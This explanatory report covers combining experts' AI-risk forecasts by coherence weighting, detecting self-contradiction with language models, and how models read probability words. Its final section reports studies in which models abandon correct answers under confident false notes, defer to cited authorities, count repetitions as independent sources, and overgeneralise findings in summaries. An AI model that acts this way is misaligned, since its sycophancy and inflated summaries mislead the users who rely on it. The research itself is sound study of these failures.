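Some older studies found no reliable link between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues reply that those studies were too small and let opposite mistakes cancel out when measuring incoherence but not when measuring error. This explanation seems fair, and the newer evidence is better, though it still suggests only a moderate link.

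### Why the moon questions are easier than extinction

Collins and colleagues suggest two reasons why coherence can go with accuracy. One applies to the turtle puzzle, which gave people enough information to calculate the right answers with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Anyone who followed the rules of probability got the answers right, so measuring coherence was nearly the same as measuring accuracy.

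The moon questions were different because coherence helped to identify the students who knew the answer. A student who knew that Armstrong was first would give him 100%, Aldrin 0% and "one or the other" 100%, without thinking about the rules of probability. A student who was guessing might easily give three probabilities that contradicted each other.

This explains why coherence weighting worked better when the researchers put all the other topics between one statement about the moon and the next. Students who didn't know the answer couldn't easily remember their earlier guess and make the next one match. Students who knew it could answer consistently without remembering what they had said before.

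Neither explanation applies easily to extinction. Nobody knows the answer the way we know who first walked on the moon, and there are no agreed background figures from which to calculate it. Coherence can still help somewhat, because an expert who combines conditional probabilities correctly gets an overall figure that fits their own beliefs. But this doesn't help if the probabilities they started with are far off.

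### Turning incoherence into a weight

The full method has five steps.

1. Collect at least two logically related probabilities from each expert. Call them p₁, p₂ and so on.
2. Find the nearest coherent set, y₁, y₂ and so on. This is the set that obeys the rules and has the smallest total of squared changes, (p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + …
3. Take the square root of that total. This is the distance, d, and it is zero for a coherent expert.
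4. Turn the distance into a weight, w, that gets smaller as d gets larger.
5. Average the adjusted probabilities by multiplying each expert's figure by that expert's weight, adding up the results and dividing by the total of the weights.

Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed the second step for whole panels. It can be done by hand for two numbers, as in Dr A's case, but can take a computer far too long when there are many connected events. Predd and colleagues found a faster method, which repairs one small group of linked probabilities at a time and cycles through the groups until the numbers settle. Their program adjusted 1,598 different forecasts in about ten seconds, while an older method had taken hours.

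Researchers have used several formulas for the fourth step. In each, the user chooses a number β, and a higher β means a larger penalty for incoherence.

- **Exponential**, which Collins's team credit to Wang's: w = e^(−βd), where e is about 2.718.
- **Linear**, from Karvetski's team: w = ((D − d) ÷ D)^β, where D is the largest distance in the group.
- **Rank**, from Fan's team: w = (1 ÷ rank)^β, where the most coherent expert has rank 1.

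Suppose we have Dr A and two other experts. Dr B gives extinction a 2% chance and coming through fine a 98% chance, which is coherent. Dr C gives 30% and 74%, which add up to 104%, so we subtract two percentage points from each.

| Expert | Extinction, as stated | Fine, as stated | Extinction, adjusted | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A | 20% | 95% | 12.5% | 0.106 |
| Dr B | 2% | 98% | 2% | 0 |
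| Dr C | 30% | 74% | 28% | 0.028 |

With equal weights, the average adjusted risk is 14.2%. We would get the same answer by averaging the stated numbers first and then adjusting the average. Pettigrew proves that the order never matters when we adjust using squared distance and take ordinary averages with fixed weights. The order can matter if we shrink the numbers in proportion instead, though the difference here is small (16.1% versus 16.3%).

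The different weights give these results.

| Weighting | Dr A | Dr B | Dr C | Weighted average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14.2% |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.97 | 14.1% |
| Exponential, β = 10 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.75 | 13.1% |
| Exponential, β = 100 | 0.00002 | 1 | 0.06 | 3.5% |
| Linear, β = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 13.0% |
| Rank, β = 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 11.0% |

The harshest setting gives almost all the weight to Dr B, whose only demonstrated skill is giving probabilities that add up to 100%. It gives Dr C almost none because Dr C's numbers add up to four points too many, an excess that could easily come from rounding. The gentlest setting gives the experts nearly equal weights. The linear formula always gives the least coherent expert no weight, however small the mistake, so Dr A would still have got zero if Dr A's numbers had added up to 104.1%.

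Collins and colleagues prefer the exponential formula because it is the most predictable and the easiest to set so that it penalizes incoherence only mildly, but they found that no method was best for every task. On the moon questions, higher values of β usually gave smaller errors. On the turtle puzzle, the harshest weights started to do worse as the groups got larger, because a larger group was more likely to include one of the four people who had answered 50% to everything, which happens to be coherent.

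### The coherent extremist

Suppose Dr D says there is a 99.99% chance of doom and a 0.01% chance of survival. These numbers add up to 100%, so the distance is zero and Dr D gets full weight. If Dr D replaces Dr B in the example, the equally weighted average is 47%. Coherence weighting raises it to 60% at β = 10 and 96% at β = 100, because the two more moderate experts made small mistakes and Dr D didn't.

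The theorem doesn't help here either. Its other half is that no rival forecast beats a coherent one in every possible future, so it gives no grounds for criticising Dr D's numbers, which are coherent. They will still score about 2.0, almost the worst possible, if humanity survives. An optimist who gives extinction a 0.01% chance is just as coherent and will score about as badly if humanity goes extinct. We need evidence about AI to judge either forecast, and checking that the probabilities add up doesn't provide any.

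Extreme views may even be easier to keep coherent, because people who are certain only have to remember 0% and 100%, like the student who knew about Armstrong. Collins and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish confident people who are wrong from confident people who are right. In a general-knowledge quiz, the confident people are usually right, but nobody can say the same about forecasts of extinction.

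Answering 50% to everything is a milder form of the problem. Some people mean that both outcomes are equally likely, and others mean "I have no idea". Karvetski and colleagues call the resulting excess of 50% answers the "fifty–fifty blip". They reduced it by asking for more related probabilities, since answering 50% for Armstrong, 50% for Aldrin and 50% for "one or the other" is incoherent.

### Interviews contain too few numbers

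Most experts who talk to journalists give one probability or none. A single number can't be incoherent, so an expert who says only "20%" looks better than Dr A, who said "20%" and then said more. A weighting scheme that rewards this would encourage experts to say less. If each pair of related numbers has a 10% chance of containing a slip, an expert who gives ten pairs has a 65% chance of at least one slip (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even though we know far more about that expert's views.

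Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, designed a method that lets experts skip questions. It can combine forecasts of different but related events, which is useful for interviews, but it can't show whether an expert would have answered a skipped question coherently. To compare experts' coherence fairly, we need their answers to the same questions, preferably with other topics in between.

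Even then, the studies mostly cover questions whose answers already existed or arrived soon, such as the winner of a basketball game or an election. Forecasters could learn from hundreds of earlier games and elections. We don't know whether coherent people are also better at judging something like extinction.

A partial test would be to ask AI experts for many related probabilities about the next few years, score the ones that resolve, and see whether the coherent experts were more accurate. This would test the right people on roughly the right subject. But in the moon experiment, coherence on one topic was only a weak guide to accuracy on another, so good results on questions about AI benchmarks or company revenue might not carry over to questions about extinction.

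### Counting the same opinion twice

All these averages treat the experts as independent sources, but experts read one another's papers and adjust to one another's views. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has said that his 10–20% already allows for other people's opinions. Suppose three experts privately put the risk at 50%, 5% and 5%, for an average of 20%. If the most worried expert, out of modesty, announces 20% instead of 50%, the average of the announced figures is only 10%.

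The worried expert's modesty has halved the group's estimate. The 50% view now has one ninth of the weight instead of a third, because the other two opinions count once on their own and again as part of the worried expert's 20%. If all three had adjusted fully, they would all have announced 20% and the average would have been right. But a reader might have taken their agreement as strong confirmation, when they agreed because they had talked to each other.

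Coherence weighting can't detect either problem, since all the announced estimates can be coherent. The best remedy is to ask experts for the estimate they would give if they ignored everyone else's. If only the adjusted estimate is available, it should count as partly a report of other people's opinions.

Averaging can go wrong in the other direction when experts know different things. Suppose everyone starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and two experts each find an argument that triples the odds, so each now says 25%. Their average is also 25%, which is right if they found the same argument. If they found two independent arguments, the odds should triple twice, to 9 to 9, and the right answer is 50%.

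Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, address this problem with a model that allows any amount of overlap between forecasters' information. They also cite a proof that a weighted average of different, well-calibrated forecasts is badly calibrated. So we need to know where two experts' numbers came from before we can combine them properly, and we can rarely learn that from a pair of quotations.

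### How much weight Dr A should lose

We can use statistics to check any proposed penalty. If experts' errors are independent and don't lean in a particular direction, the most accurate weighted average gives each expert a weight inversely proportional to their expected squared error. If we expect Dr A's squared error to be 25% larger than the others', Dr A should get 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 of the weight given to each of the others. The weight of 0.35 in the table would be right only if Dr A's expected squared error were nearly three times as large as theirs. On these assumptions, no finite expected error would justify a weight of zero.

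Real experts' errors are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. A single unexplained contradiction in an interview is much weaker evidence than a low score on a full questionnaire, and even questionnaire scores explained less than half of the variation in accuracy. Harsh penalties worked on the moon questions because some students knew the answers. Collins and colleagues also weighted those students by their coherence on *other* topics, and the gains were small and unreliable. That test is closer to our position with AI risk.

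Cutting Dr A's weight by between a tenth and a third therefore seems defensible, though this range is a judgement that nobody has tested on risks like extinction. A larger cut would require incoherent answers across many questions, from an expert who had the same chance to be incoherent as everyone else.

The exact penalty makes little difference. In the example with Dr B and Dr C, cutting Dr A's weight by a fifth moves the average from 14.2% to 14.3%, and dropping Dr A altogether moves it to 15%. Finding out what Dr A meant matters much more, so looking for the full recording is a better use of time than choosing β. If Dr A's real estimate is 20%, the equally weighted average is 16.7%, and if it is 5%, the average is 11.7%.

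Dropping Dr A would also discard claims that the bad arithmetic doesn't affect. Dr A may have described an experiment or reported what colleagues fear, and a reader can check those claims separately. The incoherence is a reason to give Dr A's probabilities less weight, but only slightly less unless there is more of it. The case for ignoring those probabilities becomes strong if Dr A sees the two numbers side by side and insists on both without adding a date or condition that would reconcile them, because it is then doubtful that either number expresses a degree of belief.

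## Can language models detect contradictions in what an expert says?

Somebody has to notice that Dr A's two numbers clash before anybody can ask what they meant. Language models are fairly good at detecting such conflicts when the two statements are side by side. They are much worse at finding the two statements in a long text, and they often don't mention conflicts unless asked to look for them.

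### A procedure for checking an interview

If a model outputs only "yes, this interview contradicts itself", a reader can't tell how it reached that answer. Splitting the job into four steps makes the answer easier to check.

1. List every claim about the risk. For each one, record the speaker, date, event, condition, horizon and strength (a number, or a word such as "unlikely"). Leave a field blank if the text doesn't fill it.
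2. Pair the claims that share an event, including pairs where one event implies something about the other.
3. Compare each pair field by field, using the six questions that separate real contradictions from apparent ones.
4. Label each pair that seems to clash as a contradiction, an apparent contradiction or undecidable.

For Dr A's interview, the first three steps produce this record.

| Field | Warning | Reassurance |
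|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Dr A | Dr A |
| Date | Late 2026 | Same interview, a few minutes later |
| Event | AI wipes out humanity | We come through fine |
| Condition | None stated | None stated |
| Horizon | 2050 | None stated |
| Strength | 20% | 95% |
| Implied risk of extinction | 20% | At most 5% |

The last row matters most. The two remarks share almost no words, so the model has to infer that extinction rules out people coming through fine. Only then can it recognize that 20% and "at most 5%" are answers to the same question.

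The label depends on how much of the interview the model has. If it has only the two quotations, the pair is undecidable, because the missing horizon or condition could be elsewhere in the interview. With the full transcript, it can choose one of the other two labels, depending on whether the transcript fills in the blanks. If the model guesses at a blank field, it can arrive at any of the three labels, so it should also quote the sentence that supports each entry.

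### Three ways to build a checker

The oldest approach uses a classifier for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. These classifiers are small and need little compute, but they compare only two sentences at a time, and somebody has to choose which two.

False alarms are a problem even for one interview. If an interview contains 40 claims about AI risk, they form 780 pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2), of which perhaps one is a real contradiction. A classifier that wrongly flags only 2% of the consistent pairs will raise about 16 false alarms. Comparing only claims about the same event greatly reduces that number. If the 40 claims cover eight events with five claims each, 80 pairs remain, and the same classifier will raise one or two false alarms.

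A simpler approach is to give a language model the whole text and ask it to list the contradictions. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on workplace policies with planted contradictions. The two models, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick, found more than 90% of the contradictions within a single document. But they also raised seven or eight false alarms for each real one they found, so a person would have to do most of the checking again.

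The third approach, which Sami and colleagues recommend, searches for suspicious pairs of sentences and then checks each pair. They needed it because one of their collections had 1,755 sentences, which form about 1.5 million pairs. Their program first adds a short note to each sentence saying what it covers and whom it applies to. A model then writes an imaginary sentence that would contradict the original, and the program looks for real sentences that resemble either the original or the imaginary one. For Dr A's warning, the imaginary sentence might be "Humanity will survive AI", which is much closer to "we will come through fine" than the warning is.

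This search produces a shortlist of pairs, and a stronger model judges each one. The researchers compared three ways of judging the same two shortlists. One came from a local government's policies, with 100 planted contradictions, and the other from a university's, with 50.

| Judge | Government: found | Government: false alarms | University: found | University: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
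| Inference classifier (DeBERTa) | 62 | 41 | 38 | 74 |
| GPT-5.1, sees the two sentences only | 81 | 29 | 43 | 29 |
| GPT-5.1, also sees five sentences either side | 76 | 5 | 43 | 6 |

Showing GPT-5.1 the surrounding sentences removed about four fifths of its false alarms, but made it miss five more real contradictions in one collection and none in the other. This is a good tradeoff for an expert's interview, since a false accusation of self-contradiction can do real damage.

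The results may not carry over fully to interviews, because the researchers wrote the planted contradictions themselves and policies state rules more plainly than people talk. But the program also found five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in the university's rules and two in a US federal agency's.

### From one document to many

*ContraDoc* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) is the first human-annotated collection of long documents that contradict themselves. GPT-4 did best of the models tested and could beat people at finding the contradictions, but it was still unreliable on those that needed more nuance and context.

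In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B on a collection of 449 documents with one inconsistent sentence each and 442 without any. None of the four prompting methods they compared was clearly best at telling the two kinds of document apart. Both models were old by then, so the results are weak evidence about newer ones.

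Tan and colleagues focused more on whether a model could point to the inconsistent sentence. They found that it helps to delete the sentences a model has flagged, ask it again about the rest, and repeat until it finds nothing more. A final check then removes the weaker suggestions. This would be easy to try on an interview, where the first contradiction a model finds may not be the most important one.

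*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* describes a harder test, which uses long technical documents into which experts inserted errors. The best model, GPT-5, found 64% of them. It also flagged 196 other passages in 50 research papers, and the researchers judged 136 of these to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. That is a far better ratio of real finds to false alarms than Sami and colleagues got from whole-document prompting. The documents and scoring differ, but a stronger model is probably part of the reason, so whole-document prompting may now work better than their comparison suggests.

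Experts' remarks are usually spread over several articles, so the work on Wikipedia is more relevant to them. An early benchmark, *WikiContradict* (2024), used conflicts that Wikipedia's editors had tagged. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) found that editors had since fixed many of those conflicts, so they looked for new ones. They checked 700 random facts with a program that searches the encyclopedia for conflicting statements. It flagged 44, of which people confirmed 23, so at least 3.3% of the facts contradict something elsewhere on the site.

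They then built a test of 955 facts, about a third of them inconsistent, and tried GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on it. Given a random pair of one inconsistent and one consistent fact, their best automatic system rated the inconsistent one more suspicious about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The system was more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced editors found 65% more inconsistencies in the same time when they used it, though that is a small sample.

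### Recognising a conflict and finding one

Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, measured the gap between how well models judge whether two given statements conflict and how well they find conflicting statements themselves. They tested 14 open models on about 22,000 pairs of texts on the same subject, such as two news reports of one event. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of real conflicts that a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

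| What the model gets | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of sentences to judge | 87% | 75% |
| The relevant sentences, to match up | 75% | 47% |
| Both full texts | 49% | 19% |

Both models could usually recognise a conflict when given a pair to judge, but they did far worse when they had to find the conflict themselves. Some of the drop may come from the answer key, since language models wrote it and human checkers agreed with it on only about 83% of the conflicts. But that can't explain the better model's full 38-point drop, because the pairs that model judged so well came from the same key.

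Training on examples of the task helps a lot. It brought the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to 51%, slightly above the Gemma model, which is about four times as large but didn't get this training. The researchers didn't test the largest commercial models, and they switched off built-in reasoning in the models they did test because it hadn't helped in a pilot study.

This gap is the best argument for the four-step procedure, which turns one hard search into many easy comparisons of the kind models do well. Newer models' results on NC-Bench's *Codex Violation Detection*, a leaderboard for fiction writing, offer some support. Each model gets a list of facts about a story and has to find the passages that contradict them. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 scored 99% and 98%, and about 95% on long passages. But invented stories are easier than interviews about AI, and the test supplies the list of facts,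 while compiling that list is the hard part of Dr A's record. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the strongest commercial models in the research papers above, date from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 probably do better than these papers suggest.

The prompts in all these tests tell the model to look for conflicts. People who ask ordinary questions don't, and models then mostly fail to mention the conflicts. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) hid two conflicting answers in a text and asked for a person's name. In texts of about 1,000 words, nearly every reply gave one name and didn't mention the other. The prompt had asked for only the name, which could explain the omission, but most conflicts still went unmentioned when the researchers dropped that instruction. Such conflicts are also common. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that searches return contradictory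 evidence for a quarter of general questions, even when the question is clear.

### What people say about politicians

The test closest to an expert's interview uses political statements. In *Misleading through Inconsistency*, Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber (2025) collected 698 pairs of statements, mostly from German and Swiss voting guides, and asked people to label each pair as consistent, inconsistent or unrelated. They told everyone to assume that the same person had made both statements on the same day, which already answers the first two of the six questions.

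The annotators often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models did as well as a typical person at predicting the majority's answer. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.63 for spotting inconsistent pairs, GPT-4 Turbo 0.62 and individual humans 0.62. The researchers estimated the highest achievable score at about 0.79.

The label "inconsistent" was broad, though. It included pairs of statements that are only in tension, such as support for data privacy and plans for precisely targeted advertising. Geoffrey Hinton's two positions on regulation might well get this label, although both could be true. Only the narrowest category, "surface contradiction", requires that the two statements can't both be true. In that category, people scored 0.42 and the better model scored 0.39.

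If careful people agree this little, a model's verdict alone shouldn't settle whether an expert contradicted themselves. The record can help, because two people who disagree about the label can at least see whether they disagree about the event, the condition or something else. Nobody seems to have tested whether filling in such a record improves agreement, and the experiment would be inexpensive.

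Using a second model to check the first can be unreliable. *MAGIC* (2025), a test of conflicts between documents, used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether other models had found the right conflicting sentences. It agreed with human judges 75% of the time about o1's answers but only 49% of the time about Mixtral's. Newer models may be better judges, but anyone who relies on one should first compare its judgments with people's on a sample.

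### Typical errors

Merging two speakers is perhaps the most embarrassing mistake, because it means accusing someone of contradicting something they never said. The Wikipedia checker sometimes treated "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round" as a conflict. It also mixed up people and things that share a name. A checker with this fault would treat Samuel Marks's warning and the Axios reporters' remark that nobody saw an imminent threat as statements by the same person.

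Ignoring dates produces a similar false alarm. Semnani and colleagues found that their system compared facts from different periods when the sentences didn't include a date. Such a system would flag Dan Hendrycks's change of mind about his p(doom) as a contradiction. News articles often give the date only once, at the top, so a program that splits them into sentences has to copy the date onto every claim.

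A checker can also report a false contradiction because it misses a condition. In the workplace policies, a general rule often stood in one sentence and its exception in the next, and most of the false alarms disappeared once GPT-5.1 was given both. But five sentences of context on either side won't always be enough for an interview, where a condition may come from a question asked ten minutes earlier. When Sami and colleagues increased the context to ten sentences, Llama 4 Maverick improved on the university's policies but got worse on the government's, so there is no single right amount of context.

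More context can even make models miss real contradictions. When the same researchers gave models search tools, the results got worse. They think this is partly because the models used unrelated passages to explain away real conflicts. This is excessive charity again, and the remedy is still to accept a condition only if the interview itself supports it.

Models also miss contradictions between statements that are far apart. In the government's policies, the models that judged pairs in context found 82% to 94% of the contradictions within one document but only 55% to 59% of those between two. Differences in wording also make contradictions harder to find. When Hossain and Karmaker searched the other text for the sentence most similar to each claim, it was the conflicting one only 37% of the time, so a checker that compares each claim only with its closest match will miss most contradictions.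 The five most similar sentences included the conflicting one 80% of the time.

Finally, a checker can mistake a difference of tone for a contradiction. Hossain and Karmaker's definition excludes differences in wording, emphasis or level of detail, but models don't always follow such rules. In a sample of 300 errors by the best model, about a fifth involved sentences that were on a related topic but didn't agree or conflict in the way the model had reported. A model could make the same mistake with "I'm frightened" and "I'm optimistic", though many AI researchers could honestly say both.

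### Turning "unlikely" into a number

Dr A gave percentages, but many experts use phrases such as "a real chance" of extinction, which make the strength field harder to fill because they can stand for very different odds. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. They had all agreed on the phrase, but when Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

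*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces the median probabilities that people in an earlier survey assigned to such phrases, along with a measure of how much their answers varied.

| Phrase | Median reading | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 90% | ± 8 points |
| Likely | 70% | ± 11 |
| About even | 50% | ± 5 |
| Unlikely | 20% | ± 15 |
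| Little chance | 10% | ± 12 |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | ± 17 |
| Almost no chance | 2% | ± 17 |

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger collection of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings each. Its scale runs from "impossible" at 0% to "definite" at 99%, with "toss-up" at 50%.

The averages are stable, but people disagree most about what phrases for small probabilities mean, and those are the phrases that matter for extinction. A spread of 15 points makes little difference to a forecast of rain, but for a risk of human extinction it covers everything from 5% to 35%, a range that includes most of the public argument about p(doom).

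How people interpret a probability word also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews studies that found people take the same word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is more severe and a lower one when the event is rarer. Human extinction is as severe as an outcome can be and has never happened, so the two effects work in opposite directions and we can't predict which is stronger.

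Language models interpret most words that express probability roughly as people do. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some words but not others, and that they diverged from people in Chinese contexts. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but mostly assigned them somewhat higher probabilities. The biggest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. The human average is misleading, because some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%.

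Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a numerical probability into a word and then, in a separate conversation, turn the word back into a number. The final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 28 for Llama 3 8B, which would have done better by answering 50% every time. An error of five points hardly matters for a 60% chance, but it could double a 5% risk or reduce it to zero.

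A model's own opinion of a claim can also affect how it interprets a speaker's belief. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked 94 people and 10 models how likely a speaker thought something was, given a sentence such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". Seven of the models answered much as people did. But when the statement could be checked, its truth affected the models' answers far more than people's, even though the question was about the speaker's belief.

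The tests covered general knowledge, so we don't know how large the effect is for forecasts. If it carries over, a model that gives extinction a low probability would record a worried expert's "likely" as a lower number than the expert meant, and an optimist's "likely" about survival as a higher number than the optimist meant.

Converting words into numbers can also make consistent statements look incoherent. In the human survey data that Petridis and colleagues used, the average probabilities people assigned to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%. An expert who says that survival is likely and extinction unlikely has made the same point twice, but a program that adds the two averages will get a total 15 percentage points short of 100%.

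Keeping the expert's word in the record with a probability range beside it is safer. Two statements should count as a contradiction only if no number in one range is consistent with any number in the other. By this test, "Extinction is unlikely" and "I'd say 10%" are compatible, but "almost certain" and "10%" for the same event are not.

"Could" needs the widest range, because it means only that the chance is above zero. Suppose Dr A had said that AI could wipe out humanity and that this was unlikely. The two remarks are consistent, but a program that treated "could" as "possible" and used the models' average would record 51% for the warning and about 20% for the reassurance, and would report a contradiction.

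## Do language models amplify confident claims that lack support?

A program that records "could" as 51% strengthens a warning by misreading one word. Language models can also strengthen a claim in less obvious ways, by adopting it because it sounds confident or by dropping the speaker's doubts when they pass it on. Recent experiments have found both problems, which are severe in some models. But the experiments mostly covered trivia, medicine and science, so applying their results to claims about AI risk takes some guesswork.

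### Which claims a model adopts

In the usual experiment, researchers give a model texts that disagree, change one feature of one text, and check which answer the model adopts. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, did this with passages from real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave the model one passage arguing yes and one arguing no, in both orders, and had it pick an answer. A passage's *win rate* is the share of these contests in which the model picked the passage's answer. If a passage is paired with ten opposing passages in both orders and the model picks the passage's answer 14 times out of 20, its win rate is 70%.

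Relevance to the question mattered most. Adding a line at the top saying the text was about the question raised a passage's win rate substantially, while adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered it slightly. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, but the result is still a useful warning. When someone asks "Will AI kill us all?", a headline may well match the question better than a careful paper on loss of control does.

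Wan and colleagues also found that a confident style didn't make a passage more convincing to models, but newer studies have found very large effects of confidence. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions with and without a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is X", where X was wrong. In seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been right. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no more wrong answers with the note than without it. Kumar and Chopra also varied how authoritative the note sounded for the five open models. A hedged suggestion misled each of these models least and a "verified" one misled it most, although both named the same wrong answer.

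*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) separated the effects of tone, source and argument in one model, Qwen3.5-27B, using 300 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in every earlier check.

| What the prompt contained besides the question | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9% |
| A hedged note from another participant, after the answer options | 6.6% |
| A confident note from the session's organiser, in the same place | 49.9% |
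| The same confident note with a false argument, before the question | 90.0% |

On average, a confident tone added 16 points to the error rate when the note stood alone and 27 when it came with an argument. A note without an argument did the most harm just before the model answered, while a note with one did the most harm before the question. Someone who pastes in an interview and then asks about it is therefore putting the expert's argument where arguments did the most harm.

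These results probably conflict with those of Wan and colleagues because the texts differed in length. Their passages ran to several hundred words and contained plenty for a model to use besides tone. A one-sentence note has little except its tone and its source, and an expert's quotation in a news story is more like the note.

### Credentials, repetition and earlier answers

Credentials have a large effect in some tests and almost none in others. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a wrong answer credited to an expert reduced four models' accuracy far more than filler text of similar length. Ni found that crediting a note to an authority instead of another participant added about 10 points to the error rate when the note gave no argument and 25 when it did. But whether the authority was a professor of the subject or just the session's organiser changed the error rate by less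 than two points.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions. Users who called themselves experts had barely more influence than users who said they were not experts. When a user quoted an unnamed expert who was wrong, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. The most harmful wording was "we think the answer is X", which cut accuracy from about 57% to 28%.

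These results fit together if models respond to the mention of an outside authority but only slightly to its quality. If so, a model may give a Nobel laureate and an anonymous "leading researcher" about the same weight. Nobody has tested this with forecasts of extinction.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open models choose between conflicting tables about people, buildings and events that don't exist, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. The models generally chose information from government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Academic titles had only a weak effect. This ranking is sensible for many facts, but it would work against an employee who warns on social media about something that official sources deny.

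The number of copies of a claim affected the models' answers far more than the number of sources, and repetition could reverse the ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, the models' answers moved towards it by an average of 30 percentage points, and all 13 models then preferred it to the government's. Two tables from two different users moved the answers by 34 points, so the models barely distinguished a second source from a repeat of the first. A single table attributed to both users moved the answers by only six points, even though just as many people supported the claim.

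This is a problem for a model that finds dozens of articles repeating Jacob Coxon's post. The tests didn't let the models reason before answering, and some of the newest models may notice that the articles share a source. But these results give no reason to expect that a model will notice this by default.

A model's earlier answer can protect it from bad advice. Ni tested Qwen3.5 on questions it answered correctly only some of the time. When it had got a question right, a bare wrong note made it give a wrong answer 28% of the time. Showing it its own earlier reasoning above the note cut that to 2%. The same reasoning worked about equally well when credited to somebody else, so the protection came mostly from the text itself rather than from whose it was.

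Unfortunately, keeping the model's earlier reasoning visible also makes its mistakes harder to correct. A correct note with no explanation fixed 80% of the model's wrong answers, but only 23% when that reasoning was visible. Adding a true explanation raised the lower figure to 71%. A user who wants a model to reconsider an estimate of extinction risk should therefore give it a reason, because another confident assertion may do very little. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) also found that conflicting evidence tended to lower models' confidence, but not by a statistically significant amount.

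All these tests used questions with a correct answer, or invented facts that the researchers controlled. Nobody can show that a model was right about extinction before an expert persuaded it to change its answer. Ni points out that following a confident source is often reasonable when a model doesn't know something. However, Ni also cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which models rarely followed wrong peers on facts they knew, but almost always did on questions nobody could answer. The chance of extinction by 2050 is closer to the second kind of question.

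### What happens to certainty in a summary

A model can misreport a claim without adopting it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that make a finding broader: dropping a quantity, putting a past result into the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

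When summarizing research, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the findings in 26–73% of cases. For 100 medical articles that specialists had also summarized for other doctors, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. This is a demanding comparison, since a university press office might have done much worse than the specialists.

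Some of these changes are harmless. "Coffee did not increase" and "coffee does not increase" will mean the same to most readers, although the second claims more. Dropping a quantity is more serious for AI risk. Shortening the AI Impacts survey to "AI researchers expect disaster", for example, would attribute to the whole field a view that most respondents don't hold. *Generics in science communication* (2026) warns that chatbots may summarise findings more broadly than the experts behind them would think justified.

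Asking models for accuracy mostly made them overgeneralise more. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled. The table shows how many summaries, out of 100 medical abstracts, added a generalisation the abstract didn't contain.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
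| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy in a prompt might make it more likely, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. This is a guess, and Claude's improvement shows it isn't true of every model.

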